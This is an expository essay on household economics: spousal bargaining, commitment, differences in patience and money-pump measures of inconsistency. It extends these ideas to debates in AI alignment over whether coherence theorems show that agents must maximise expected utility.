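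Partners who knew little about each other's finances were also more likely to save in individual accounts, according to *Strategic Household Savings in Kenya* (2014), a summary of the experiment by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. Poor information was unrelated to differences in patience, so the two look like separate reasons for keeping money apart. Partners who agreed about saving might still hide money from each other.

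Some savers seem to use high withdrawal fees to protect their money from a spouse. Schaner's *The Cost of Convenience* describes an experiment that provided ATM cards for a random subset of 1,100 new bank accounts in rural Kenya. The cards halved the cost of withdrawals, but they increased the use only of joint accounts and accounts owned by men. Schaner found that bargaining power within the household played a large part in this difference. One plausible reason is that a woman finds it harder to refuse her husband money when she can withdraw it cheaply.

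### Which choices pass and which fail

Couples in these studies mostly pass tests of efficiency when they divide a given budget among things to buy, and they come closest to sharing risk in their spending on food. They fail when they allocate work and manure between plots that different people control, when one of them has an unusually good year, and when they choose where to save.

Differences between countries could explain this pattern, because many of the passes come from places such as France and Canada and many of the failures from African farms. But in the 2014 survey of Burkina Faso, the same households passed one kind of test and failed the other, which suggests that country isn't the whole explanation and that the kind of choice seems to matter too. A couple buying food together spend money they already have, and both can see the result, whereas a wife who lends her field or puts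 her savings in a joint account gives up some control over what happens next.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the failures:

- **Hidden information.** Ashraf's and Schaner's experiments support this one. Agüero adds that a household can pass a spending test even if its members hide money from each other. This is easy to see if a husband who conceals cash from his wife also conceals it from the interviewer, who then records only the money that the couple share. But both spouses can see the rain, and everyone in the experiment with public windfalls knew about them. Hidden information may explain some of the waste in these studies, but couples also keep apart money that they both know about.

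- **Insecure land rights.** A wife with too little labour for her field could let her husband farm it in return for part of the harvest, and both could gain. Udry suggests that she may refuse because farmers in Burkina Faso keep their claim to land by using it. If her husband farmed the field year after year, she might lose it. This would explain why the couple don't move the land, but not why they don't move the manure.

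- **Weak enforcement.** Couples might instead trade labour, with the wife paying her husband to work on her plot. But she may not be able to watch him all day, and she can't take him to court if he works slowly. Udry cites studies from several African countries in which husbands sometimes compensated their wives for farm work, often with quarrels over how much they had done. None reported a wife paying her husband. Weak enforcement could also explain the rainfall results. Duflo and Udry point out that a spouse who has a good year must find it worthwhile to keep sharing, so a couple who can't bind themselves may have to let the lucky one keep more.

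- **Social norms.** The contrast between yams and cocoa is the best evidence for this explanation, because the same men controlled both crops and the money went to different uses. In parts of West Africa, a husband also gives his wife a fixed sum for meals, and custom leaves her to find the rest. Duflo suggests that couples follow simple rules like these because constant negotiation over who owes what would be difficult and unpleasant.

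A norm can reduce waste as well as cause it. The yam rule stops a man from spending the proceeds as he likes, which looks inefficient if the family already has plenty to eat. But it also protects spending on food and schooling without anyone having to bargain for it each year. Duflo and Udry suggest that the threat of social punishment for misusing yam money makes sharing it easier to enforce. The norm may therefore partly make up for weak enforcement.

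Duflo suggests that the farming result may also arise because people work partly to improve their bargaining position. If a husband's say depends on what he harvests rather than what he could have harvested, he has a reason to put manure on his own plot even when it would grow more on his wife's. An efficient couple would avoid this by having him farm her land and promise her a share of the proceeds, but she would have to trust him to keep that promise after she gave up the field.

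How wasteful these couples are depends on what we count as an available alternative. If a wife would lose her field by lending it, and no promise from her husband could prevent that, the bigger harvest was never available to her on acceptable terms. Udry's figure of about 6 per cent compares each household's output with what its own land, labour and manure could have produced, so it includes gains that the couple could have reached only by relying on promises they could not enforce. The same ambiguity affects the claim that capable agents take every available gain, since two agents may understand a good trade perfectly and still be unable to enforce it.

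## Evidence from couples followed over time

Couples can lose out when they can't enforce promises to share future income. Suppose a couple's income for the year is £100, each spouse has an even chance of earning all of it, and each spouse's utility is the square root of what they have to spend. If they agree in advance to split the money equally and keep to it, each gets a utility of √50, or 7.07, whoever earns it. But if they can't enforce that agreement, the earner may have more say and keep £75, leaving £25 for the other. The earner's utility is then √75, or 8.66, and the other's is 5. Before they know who will earn the money, each can expect an average utility of 6.83, the same as from a certain £46.65, which is £3.35 less than they would get from an equal split.

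The 75 to 25 split is ex post efficient because, once the money has arrived, neither spouse could have more without the other having less. It is not ex ante efficient, because a plan made at the outset would have been better for both. With these utilities, the household chooses this split when the earner's Pareto weight is about 0.63. Each spouse's weight is therefore about 0.63 if they earn the money and 0.37 if the other spouse does. An ex ante efficient couple would keep the weights the same whoever earned the money.

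Economists say a couple who keep their weights fixed in this way have full commitment. Such a couple maximises the same weighted sum every year, as a unitary household would. Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* that their test, which looks at changes in behaviour after the wedding, can't distinguish full commitment from the unitary model. Evidence that couples don't fully commit is therefore also evidence that they don't keep to one ranking.

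### When a spouse can leave

Nobody can legally sign away the right to divorce, which is one reason to doubt that couples commit fully. Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, introduced a weaker assumption to family economics, now usually called limited commitment. The couple make a plan when they marry and keep to it until one of them would be better off leaving. They then change the plan just enough to make that spouse willing to stay. For each spouse, the rule is

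μ this year = μ last year + ν

where μ is the spouse's Pareto weight and ν is the smallest increase that would keep them in the marriage. As long as both prefer to stay, ν is zero and the weights don't move. Full commitment is the special case in which nobody can leave, or ever wants to. At the other extreme is no commitment, where the spouses bargain afresh every year and past agreements count for nothing.

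To compare the three, suppose A earns all £100 in year 1, each spouse earns £50 in year 2, and B earns all £100 in year 3. Living alone costs more, so a spouse who left would live only as well on all their earnings as they would on 60 per cent of that amount within the couple. For simplicity, suppose each spouse considers only the current year. The table shows how much A and B each have to spend, in pounds.

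| | Year 1: A earns £100 | Year 2: each earns £50 | Year 3: B earns £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Limited commitment | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 40 and 60 |
| No commitment | 75 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 75 |

Under limited commitment, A gets £60 in year 1 because A would leave if offered less. In year 2 leaving would be worth only £30 to either spouse, so the split stays at 60 to 40, although B now earns as much as A and would get more if they renegotiated. As Theloudis and colleagues observe, this model still assumes a good deal of commitment. It also preserves most of the insurance. If chance decides who earns the £100, a 60 to 40 split in the earner's favour gives each spouse an average utility of 7.04, close to the 7.07 from an equal split.

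The differences matter for policies such as child benefit. Under full commitment, a benefit introduced after the wedding can't change how a couple divide their resources, whoever receives it. With no commitment, a benefit paid to the mother increases her bargaining power for as long as the payments last. Under limited commitment, it changes the division only if it makes leaving attractive enough, but her gain can then outlast the benefit.

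Limited commitment can also distort saving, because the couple's wealth affects what each would have after a divorce. Theloudis and colleagues note that spouses may save more than they otherwise would to improve their position if they leave.

### Tests with wages and inheritances

Mazzocco tested full commitment with American data on household spending. A household that plans ahead chooses how to divide its spending between this year and next. Under full commitment, news about one spouse's income should affect that choice only by making the couple as a whole richer or poorer. Mazzocco derived the conditions that spending must satisfy with and without commitment, showed that the conditions with commitment are a special case of those without it, and rejected full commitment. The result shows that the spouses' weights change over time, but it can't distinguish limited commitment from no commitment.

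*Household Sharing and Commitment* (Lise and Yamada, 2019) uses a Japanese survey that records spending on each spouse separately, as well as how they use their time. It found that when one spouse's wage rose unexpectedly by a large amount, the household gave more weight to that spouse's wishes. Small surprises had no such effect, and the change was twice as big in the year before a divorce. Limited commitment predicts this pattern, because a small raise seldom makes leaving attractive and couples close to divorce have the least reason to stay. An earlier version (Lise and Yamada, 2014) reports that unexpected changes in relative wages during the marriage affected the weight given to the wife's wishes about half as strongly as differences in relative wages between couples did.

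Inheritances provide another test, since under Japanese law each spouse keeps their own inheritance after a divorce. Belloc, Molina and Velilla (2025), in *Inheritance Shocks and Expenditure Patterns*, followed 772 Japanese couples between 2003 and 2019 and allowed for whether each spouse had expected to inherit. When husbands inherited, their spending on themselves grew by about 33 per cent more than it otherwise would have. When wives inherited, their spending on themselves grew by 27 per cent more, while their husbands' spending on themselves fell by 27 per cent relative to what it would otherwise have been. Under full commitment, an unexpected inheritance should make both spouses better off, so the husbands' loss is the strongest evidence here against full commitment.

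These estimates are based on a few dozen inheritances, because only about 1 per cent of husbands or wives inherited in any given year. An inheritance also usually follows a parent's death, which could change what the heir wants to spend. Husbands cut back by about as much after their wives' small inheritances as after large ones. This is evidence against full commitment, but it doesn't fit limited commitment well either, since a small inheritance should rarely tempt a wife to leave.

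Changes in divorce law directly alter the value of leaving a marriage. Voena (2015) used a limited-commitment model to study American laws that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In states that divided property equally, these laws were associated with higher household saving and less paid work by wives. Under full commitment, a new law should not change how already-married couples share their resources. Saving measures this sharing less directly than each spouse's own spending does, because people may also save more when they think divorce has become more likely.

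### Old wage changes and today's working hours

To distinguish limited commitment from no commitment, economists need to know whether past changes in power still matter. Theloudis and colleagues looked for signs of this in the hours that American couples worked between 1999 and 2019. They used data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviewed the couples every two years, and included only couples in which both partners had jobs.

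A wife's current wage is a poor guide to her power because a raise also makes each hour of work pay better. Her husband's wage is more useful. Once the researchers account for his earnings and the couple's income and wealth, an unexpected rise in his hourly wage should affect her hours only by weakening her position, so she has less leisure and works more. Wage changes from earlier years also help. If the wife got an unexpected raise two years ago and still has the extra power it gave her, she should work less now and her husband should work more.

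| Effect on a spouse's hours today | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wage rises now | None | More work | More work |
| Own wage rose in the past | None | None | Less work |
| Partner's wage rose in the past | None | None | More work |

Most of the effects estimated from 8,513 observations had the signs in the last column. For example, husbands worked more after their wives' wages rose, and both spouses worked less after their own past raises. Theloudis and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment, with p-values of 0.1 per cent or less in their simplest version.

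However, past wages have only a small effect on power. In a more detailed version of the model, a 10 per cent wage surprise two years ago raises a husband's Pareto weight today by only about 0.1 per cent. The estimate for wives is slightly smaller and could be zero. In another version, if a spouse's past weight was 1 per cent higher, today's weight is about 0.015 per cent higher. A value of zero would mean no commitment, so these couples are closer to bargaining afresh than the label "limited commitment" suggests. These estimates are averages, and couples differ widely, with many showing no change in power at all.

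The American study could not formally reject limited commitment, because that model allows every variable in the test to matter. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) made the test stricter by requiring each effect to have the right sign. For instance, if a wife worked more after a lucky raise in the past, that would count against all three models. The paper applied the test to 39,804 households in 15 European countries, using surveys from 2005 to 2019.

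The tests rejected both full commitment and no commitment in 11 countries. They could not reject full commitment in Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. They did not reject limited commitment anywhere, although Greece was borderline. The clearest pattern is that people work less if their own wages rose unexpectedly in the past, which holds for at least one sex in each of the 11 countries.

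The effects of a partner's wages are less clear, since most estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In France, one significant estimate has the wrong sign for limited commitment, as husbands worked less when their wives had received raises in the past. Imprecise estimates also make the test of limited commitment easy to pass, because it specifies only the signs of the effects and fails only if one is clearly wrong. In the four countries where full commitment was not rejected, the data are compatible with either model.

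Both wage studies follow only two-earner couples who stay together for at least three rounds of interviews, so they leave out many of the marriages in which the threat to leave was most serious.

### Two consistent people, one inconsistent household

A household's choices over time can also look inconsistent because its members differ in patience. Economists usually describe patience by a discount factor, the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after a year's wait. Someone with a constant discount factor is time-consistent, so if they prefer £100 today to £110 in a year, they also prefer £100 in ten years to £110 in eleven.

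Suppose A's discount factor is 0.5 and B's is 0.9. They can have a modest new kitchen now, worth 10 units of utility to each, or wait a year for a better one worth 13. The better kitchen is worth only 6.5 today to A, who therefore wants the modest one, but 11.7 to B, who would rather wait. If the couple give both partners equal weight, waiting is worth an average of 9.1, so they choose the modest kitchen.

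Suppose the same two kitchens are available in ten and eleven years instead. Each partner's preference is the same as before, but that far ahead, each kitchen is worth less than a hundredth of a unit to A, while to B they are worth about 3.5 and 4.1. The average is 1.75 for the modest kitchen and 2.04 for the better one, so the couple plan to wait for the better one. In year ten, A cares about the kitchen again. If the couple again give both partners equal weight, they abandon the plan and take the modest kitchen, although neither partner has changed their mind.

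Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that this problem is general. When people who differ in patience must choose a single stream of consumption that they all share, any efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless one person decides everything. *Consume now or later?* (Adams, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) explains that a group that adds up its members' utilities is present-biased, meaning that it minds a delay more when the delay starts now than when it starts later. This happens because, as in the kitchen example, the patient members' preferences dominate the total more as a benefit gets further away.

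With many members, the group can follow a formula that psychologists and economists often use for impulsive individuals. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t years away is

1 ÷ (1 + t)

A one-year delay starting now halves a benefit's value to the group, but a one-year delay starting in ten years reduces it by only a twelfth. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Someone who saw only the group's choices might conclude that its members lacked self-control, even if every one of them was consistent.

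Differences in patience also make commitment harder. Adams and colleagues point out that an efficient lifetime plan gives the impatient spouse more in the early years and the patient spouse more later. As the impatient spouse's share falls, leaving becomes more attractive to them, because the years that favoured them have passed and they care little about the marriage's distant benefits. The couple may then have to renegotiate in the impatient spouse's favour.

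### Spanish couples over four quarters

Adams and colleagues tested whether differences in patience could explain what couples buy. They used a Spanish spending survey from 1985 to 1997 and tested 2,083 couples separately, each over four consecutive quarters. The data covered eight kinds of goods, including food, clothing, heating and petrol. Like the study of Russian couples, theirs used revealed-preference tests and compared the results with those for randomly chosen baskets.

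| Model | Real couples that pass | Random baskets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tastes and one discount rate for the household | 14% | 15% |
| Separate tastes and discount rates, with fixed Pareto weights | 97% | 41% |

The single-chooser model fit real couples' purchases no better than it fit random baskets. When the model allowed spouses to differ in patience, almost every couple passed a test that most random baskets failed. Adams and colleagues also tried a version in which both spouses had the same discount rate but their power could shift, and it explained the purchases much less well. They conclude that differences in patience were a more important source of these couples' inconsistency than shifts in power.

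Their comparison with people living alone supports that conclusion less strongly than they suggest. For 189 singles, the pass rate for the single-chooser model was 14 percentage points higher than for random baskets. If the test was as demanding for singles as for couples, only about 30 per cent of singles passed, so differences between spouses can't be the only reason the model fails. The couples' model also had an advantage because the researchers could divide most goods between the spouses in whatever way fitted best, as the survey didn't record who consumed what.

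Errors in the survey may explain the singles' failures. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, analysed Spanish singles and couples with a method that allows people to misreport individual purchases as long as they report their total spending correctly on average. They rejected a constant discount rate for couples but not for singles. Like Adams and colleagues, they attribute the couples' inconsistency to combining two people's preferences. The Spanish survey contains far fewer singles than couples, which makes violations among singles harder to detect and may explain part of the contrast.

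In the Spanish study, 97 per cent of the couples fit a model in which power never shifts, which seems to conflict with the evidence against full commitment. Adams and colleagues suggest that errors in the statistical model or the data could explain Mazzocco's rejection of full commitment. But their test covers only a year and leaves out couples whose employment status or number of children changed. Under limited commitment, most of the remaining couples would have had no reason to renegotiate in so short and settled a period. The test also assumes that couples can foresee their incomes and prices and can borrow and save freely, so it doesn't measure how couples respond to surprises, whereas the wage and inheritance studies do.

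A couple can have an inconsistent discount rate and still have a single utility function. If their weights stay fixed, they always maximise the same weighted sum of their discounted lifetime utilities. This sum ranks every complete plan, even though the couple's preference for sooner over later depends on the date. The couple with the kitchen would act on a single ranking if they kept to their plan and waited in year ten. If they gave both partners equal weight again, they would be maximising a different sum and would no longer be acting on a single ranking. The 97 per cent of Spanish couples who passed the second test may therefore have acted on a single ranking for that year, despite failing the usual test of consistency over time.

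## Whether an efficient household can be exploited

A couple can be efficient in every choice and still lose out over a series of them, so tests of whether a couple is efficient don't show whether a trader could exploit it.

Consider again a couple in which A wants only food and B wants only clothing. They have £100 a week to spend, and this time prices change. Suppose that each week the partner whose good is more expensive has most of the power.

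| | Price of food | Price of clothing | A controls | B controls | Food bought | Clothing bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £80 | £20 | 40 | 20 | £80 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | £20 | £80 | 20 | 40 | £80 |

Each week's purchase is efficient, because A could have had more food only if B had less clothing. But each week the couple paid £100 for one basket when the other cost £80. In week 1 they chose the basket with more food over the one with more clothing, and in week 2 they did the opposite, so no single ranking of the baskets explains both choices.

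If prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each basket in the week when it costs £80 and sell it to the couple in the week when they pay £100. The trader makes £40 for every £200 the couple spend. The couple pay no more than they would in a shop, so the £40 is a saving they missed. If they had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, they would have spent £160 and had £40 left to share. Over the fortnight, A would still have had 60 units of food and B 60 of clothing.

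If food and clothing matter equally to them in both weeks, both partners would prefer that plan. So the couple are ex post efficient, because they waste nothing within a week, but not ex ante efficient. To follow the better plan, A would have to give up half the food in week 1, when A has most of the power, and trust B to give up half the clothing in week 2, when B has most of the power.

Fixed equal shares remove the problem. If each partner always controls £50, the couple buy 25 units of food and 50 of clothing in week 1, and 50 and 25 in week 2. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost £125, which they couldn't afford, so a single ranking can explain both choices.

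Power can also shift without creating a cycle. At these prices, the purchases contradict a single ranking only if the partner whose good is expensive controls more than two-thirds of the budget. Shifting power to the partner whose good is cheap would not cause a contradiction, however large the shift.

### How much a trader could take

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this calculation into an index. For a set of periods in which a household's choices form a cycle, the index is

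(the trader's total profit from the cycle) ÷ (the household's total spending in those periods)

For the couple above it is £40 ÷ £200, or 20 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of checkout records from four grocery stores in an American city. The records cover food purchases by 494 households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 made choices that contradicted a single ranking at least once, but the typical index was only about 6 per cent, or $13 of an average month's food spending. The median household had two conflicts among the 325 possible pairs of periods. If those conflicts involved four separate periods, a trader could have taken roughly 1 per cent of what the household spent on food over the two years.

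The data don't fully capture coupons, so errors in the recorded prices could explain amounts this small. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that every household had a single ranking, although they note that their test rejects too rarely.

A household whose members take turns getting their way can look nearly consistent when prices barely change, so a small index doesn't show that power within the household is stable. When two periods conflict, the trader's profit is the sum over all goods of the change in price times the change in the quantity the household buys. For the couple above, that is £1 × 20 for food plus £1 × 20 for clothing, or £40. If each price had moved by only 10p and the couple had bought the same two baskets, the trader would have made £4.

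The index was also higher for smaller households, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement between members were the main cause. And nobody was trading against these families. Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character" and use it only to measure how inconsistent the purchases were.

Even a household with a single utility function can fail a broad enough test of this kind. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example like the following. A family buys one unit each of two goods when each costs £1. In a later, festive week, when each costs £2, it buys two units of each. A trader who bought the larger basket and sold the smaller one in the first week, then reversed both trades in the festive week, would lose £2 and then gain £4. But the family has not contradicted itself, because it couldn't afford the larger basket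 in the first week.

Lanier and colleagues therefore distinguish pumps in which the trader may lose money in some rounds from those in which the trader never does. A household's purchases fit a single ranking exactly when no trader could profit from them without losing money in at least one round. The couple who want food and clothing fail this narrower test, because the trader gains £20 from them every week.

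### A committee in which every member has a veto

A trader can do more damage if the couple store their goods and can trade them. Suppose they hold 40 units of food and 20 of clothing when B takes control. The trader offers 19 units of food and 39 of clothing for everything they have, and B accepts. When A regains control, the trader offers 38 units of food and 18 of clothing for everything they now have, and A accepts. Each swap helps one partner and hurts the other, so neither swap is inefficient by itself. Together, the swaps leave A with two fewer units of food and B with two fewer units of clothing.

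Foresight could prevent this, because B has no reason to accept the first offer if the clothing will soon go back to the trader. Giving each partner a veto would also work, because A would have blocked the first swap, which took away 21 units of food.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth built a general theory on this kind of veto in *Why Subagents?* (2019). For example, a committee might change what it has only if every member agrees. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, but it will swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

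No trader can use this committee as a money pump, because it accepts a trade only if no member's utility falls. After any series of trades, every member likes what the committee holds at least as much as what it held at the start.

The committee also has no utility function, because its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom pizza, it would switch to mushroom for a small bonus, such as a pound coin, but the member who loves pepperoni would still veto the switch.

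No utility function fits the preferences of such a committee. Suppose A and B form one and compare three baskets. X has 40 units of food and 20 of clothing, Y has 20 and 40, and X− has 39 and 19. The committee has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and X−, but it prefers X to X−. If options it has no preference between had equal utility, X and X− would both have the same utility as Y, so the committee could not prefer X to X−. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses the same reasoning with three pizzas.

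According to *Why Subagents?*, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options that contain no cycles. A single ranking needs one member, and the pizza example needs two. As with the collective model, finding a committee that fits a system's choices doesn't show that the committee's members exist.

### Where households fit the picture

Wentworth's main example of such a committee is a financial market. Its traders accept only deals that suit them, yet the market as a whole has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. Wentworth calls such internal facts "hidden state".

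Suppose two people own 60 peppers and 20 mushrooms between them. A's utility is peppers² × mushrooms, and B's is peppers × mushrooms². Someone offers them 30 peppers for 10 mushrooms. If A owns everything, A accepts because A's utility rises from 72,000 to 81,000, but if B owns everything, B refuses because B's utility would fall from 24,000 to 9,000. An observer who knew only the total number of peppers and mushrooms could not predict whether the household would accept.

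Power plays the same part in a household. It doesn't appear in the shopping records, but it changes what the couple buy. It can also depend on the past, as in the studies that found that old pay rises slightly affect how much couples work today.

Unlike Wentworth's committee, households keep choosing when their members disagree. The committee can always keep what it has, but a family that needs dinner must buy something, and a veto doesn't settle what to buy. Families also make changes that leave one member worse off. When Japanese wives inherited money, their husbands spent less on themselves than they otherwise would have. A husband with a veto over any cut to his own spending could have prevented that. He may have accepted less to keep the marriage, but then the couple's bargain depended on what would happen if the marriage ended, and a change in that could shift the balance again.

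A record of forced choices can also misrepresent the chooser. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about the data developers use to align AI systems with human values. People who must pick one of two options, even when they can't compare them, may look irrational when they aren't. A shopping survey likewise records a choice every week, whether or not the partners agreed on it.

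An efficient household is safe from money pumps if its members have fixed weights and stick to them, or if each member can block any loss. If power shifts back and forth between them, they need some other protection, such as the foresight to refuse the first bad trade.

### Avoiding losses and taking gains

A veto protects a couple from losses, but it can make them miss gains. Suppose a trader makes two offers. In one, A gives up a pepper and B receives two mushrooms. In the other, B gives up two mushrooms and A receives three peppers. A vetoes the first and B vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, A would have had two more peppers and B would have lost nothing. A could then have given B one pepper, leaving each one pepper better off.

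No trader can money-pump this couple, but they can pass up a sure gain. Writers on coherence sometimes call immunity to money pumps weak efficiency, and never passing up a sure gain strong efficiency. Neither is the same as Pareto efficiency in a single choice.

One view is that the weak property is much more common. Competition tends to eliminate firms and markets that rivals can drain of money, but it puts less pressure on those that miss some gains. We might therefore expect many successful systems to resemble the committee more than a single maximiser.

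The opposing view is that capable partners would find a way to take the gains because they value them. They could pay each other on the side, as A does with the spare pepper. If they couldn't, they might make an agreement in advance. Suppose they will receive one of two equally likely offers: A gains £1,000,000 and B loses £1, or B gains £1,000,000 and A loses £1. Before they know which it will be, both would do well to promise to accept either. *Why Not Subagents?* goes further and argues that committee members would sign contracts that complete their shared preferences.

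Household evidence suggests that side deals are often hard to make work. The farming couples in Udry's study of Burkina Faso passed up part of a possible harvest, perhaps because they couldn't enforce a deal to share it. The promise in the million-pound example is easy to keep because it costs the unlucky partner only £1. Couples pass up gains when keeping the promise would cost much more, or when neither partner can check whether the other has kept it.

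### What the theorems prove

The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* illustrates this with someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who therefore wastes money on taxis. The example shows that cyclic preferences are costly, but not that incomplete ones are, because someone who doesn't rank the cities can stay where they are and spend nothing on taxis.

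The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the premise. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. One of these is completeness, which means that the preferences have no gaps. The theorem does not mention dominated strategies.

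Other theorems do refer to sure losses, but they don't fill this gap. Dutch book arguments show that people with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't restrict what people prefer. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that an agent avoids dominated policies only by maximising expected utility. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive (if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z).

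Philosophers have also tried to show that a trader could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades. With the baskets above, such an agent might swap X for Y and then Y for X−, ending up with less than it had. Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make the second swap. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up X, it refuses X− and keeps Y. Thornley shows that the agent can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

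The policy is harder to follow for a couple who take turns. When A regains control, A wants X−, which has 39 units of food instead of 20. Refusing X− goes against A's own preference, though not against any preference the partners share. A household can protect itself in this way only if the partner in charge keeps to a rule that leaves that partner worse off.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, replied to Thornley online. He argued that once the agent holds Y, the fact that it could have had X is no reason to refuse X−. In his view, a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Thornley answered that the coherence argument is a prediction about what advanced AI systems will do, not a theory of what is rational, and that such systems might well follow the policy. Thornley has the stronger argument on the narrower question of prediction,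 because if an AI system could follow the policy, the fact that it avoids dominated strategies wouldn't show that its preferences are complete.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions about rationality. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, using the example of someone who may be unable to compare a scuba holiday with a safari. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers agents whose preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. No series of trades can force such an agent into a loss, even if its preferences are incomplete.

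A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that the policy gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up X for Y, it acts as if it preferred Y to X−. Thornley agreed that an agent could eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, but only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objected that Petersen's proposal only moves this narrowing of the agent's choices to the beginning.

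Several commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was unfair, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is plainly relevant to coherence. Thornley replied that the label doesn't matter if the premise is false. One of them also found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Others suggested markets, and pointed out that forming a preference between every pair of options takes effort. An agent that carelessly filled the gaps in its preferences could also create cycles, which would make it easier to exploit.

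### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Even if a theorem connected exploitation to utility maximisation, capable agents might not avoid every money pump. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects three claims that the argument needs to be useful: that agents who violate any of the four conditions are exploitable, that advanced AI won't be exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it does.

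Bales objects to the first claim because of continuity, a different condition from the one Thornley disputes. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it would pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of some disaster and would still pay it however small the chance became. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences does work when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

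On the second claim, Bales notes that successful organisations make exploitable choices. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, even if each member's own preferences are consistent. Democracies can also choose in cycles as governments change. Companies and democracies survive in competitive settings anyway, perhaps because the cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

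Protection against exploitation benefits an agent only if it meets a trader who could exploit it. To exploit the couple in the first example, the trader would have to know when power was about to shift and be able to supply both goods. Anyone who knew that much might find it easier to cheat them in some other way. Full protection also takes computing power and development effort that could be used for something else. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, but not all the way, and that it will matter most where exploitation is a serious risk.

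His objection to the third claim is that any behaviour can count as maximising something. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a second penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can explain this by supposing that they value bananas most at one moment, carrots at the next and apples after that. Likewise, the couple have a single ranking if we let it depend on who has power that week. Letting it depend on who gets what isn't enough, because A receives all the food and B all the clothing, so the contents of each basket already determine who gets what.

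The claim that an agent has a utility function therefore has content only if we restrict what the function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell, lets it depend only on the final outcome. Suppose an agent can move between any two states at every step but always stays where it is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this behaviour is optimal only if the agent values all final states equally. The proof doesn't involve a trader or money pump, but it covers only situations without uncertainty.

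A committee with vetoes can behave this way. If it stays where it is because every move would hurt someone, it fails Wentworth and Lorell's test for a single ranking, even though it wastes nothing by its members' standards. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also asked why we should expect a superintelligence to care only about such outcomes.

The unitary model makes testable predictions for the same reason. If a household's utility function could depend on who receives the income, economists could reconcile the British child benefit results with the model by saying that families like children's clothes more when mothers receive the money.

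## Whether members would contract to become one maximiser

In 2019 Wentworth argued that a committee in which every member has a veto has no utility function and doesn't need one, because nobody can exploit it. He later changed his mind about whether it needs one. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with persuading him that such a committee follows a dominated strategy. Its members block changes that together would leave them all better off, so they have a reason to sign a contract allowing those changes. Once they have signed every such contract, the committee acts on a single ranking. If the argument applies to any group, it should apply to couples who live together, since few groups have more to gain from a lasting agreement.

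### The pizza contract

In the essay's example, the two authors choose a pizza together. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David have one pizza and receive offers to swap it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. Both would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

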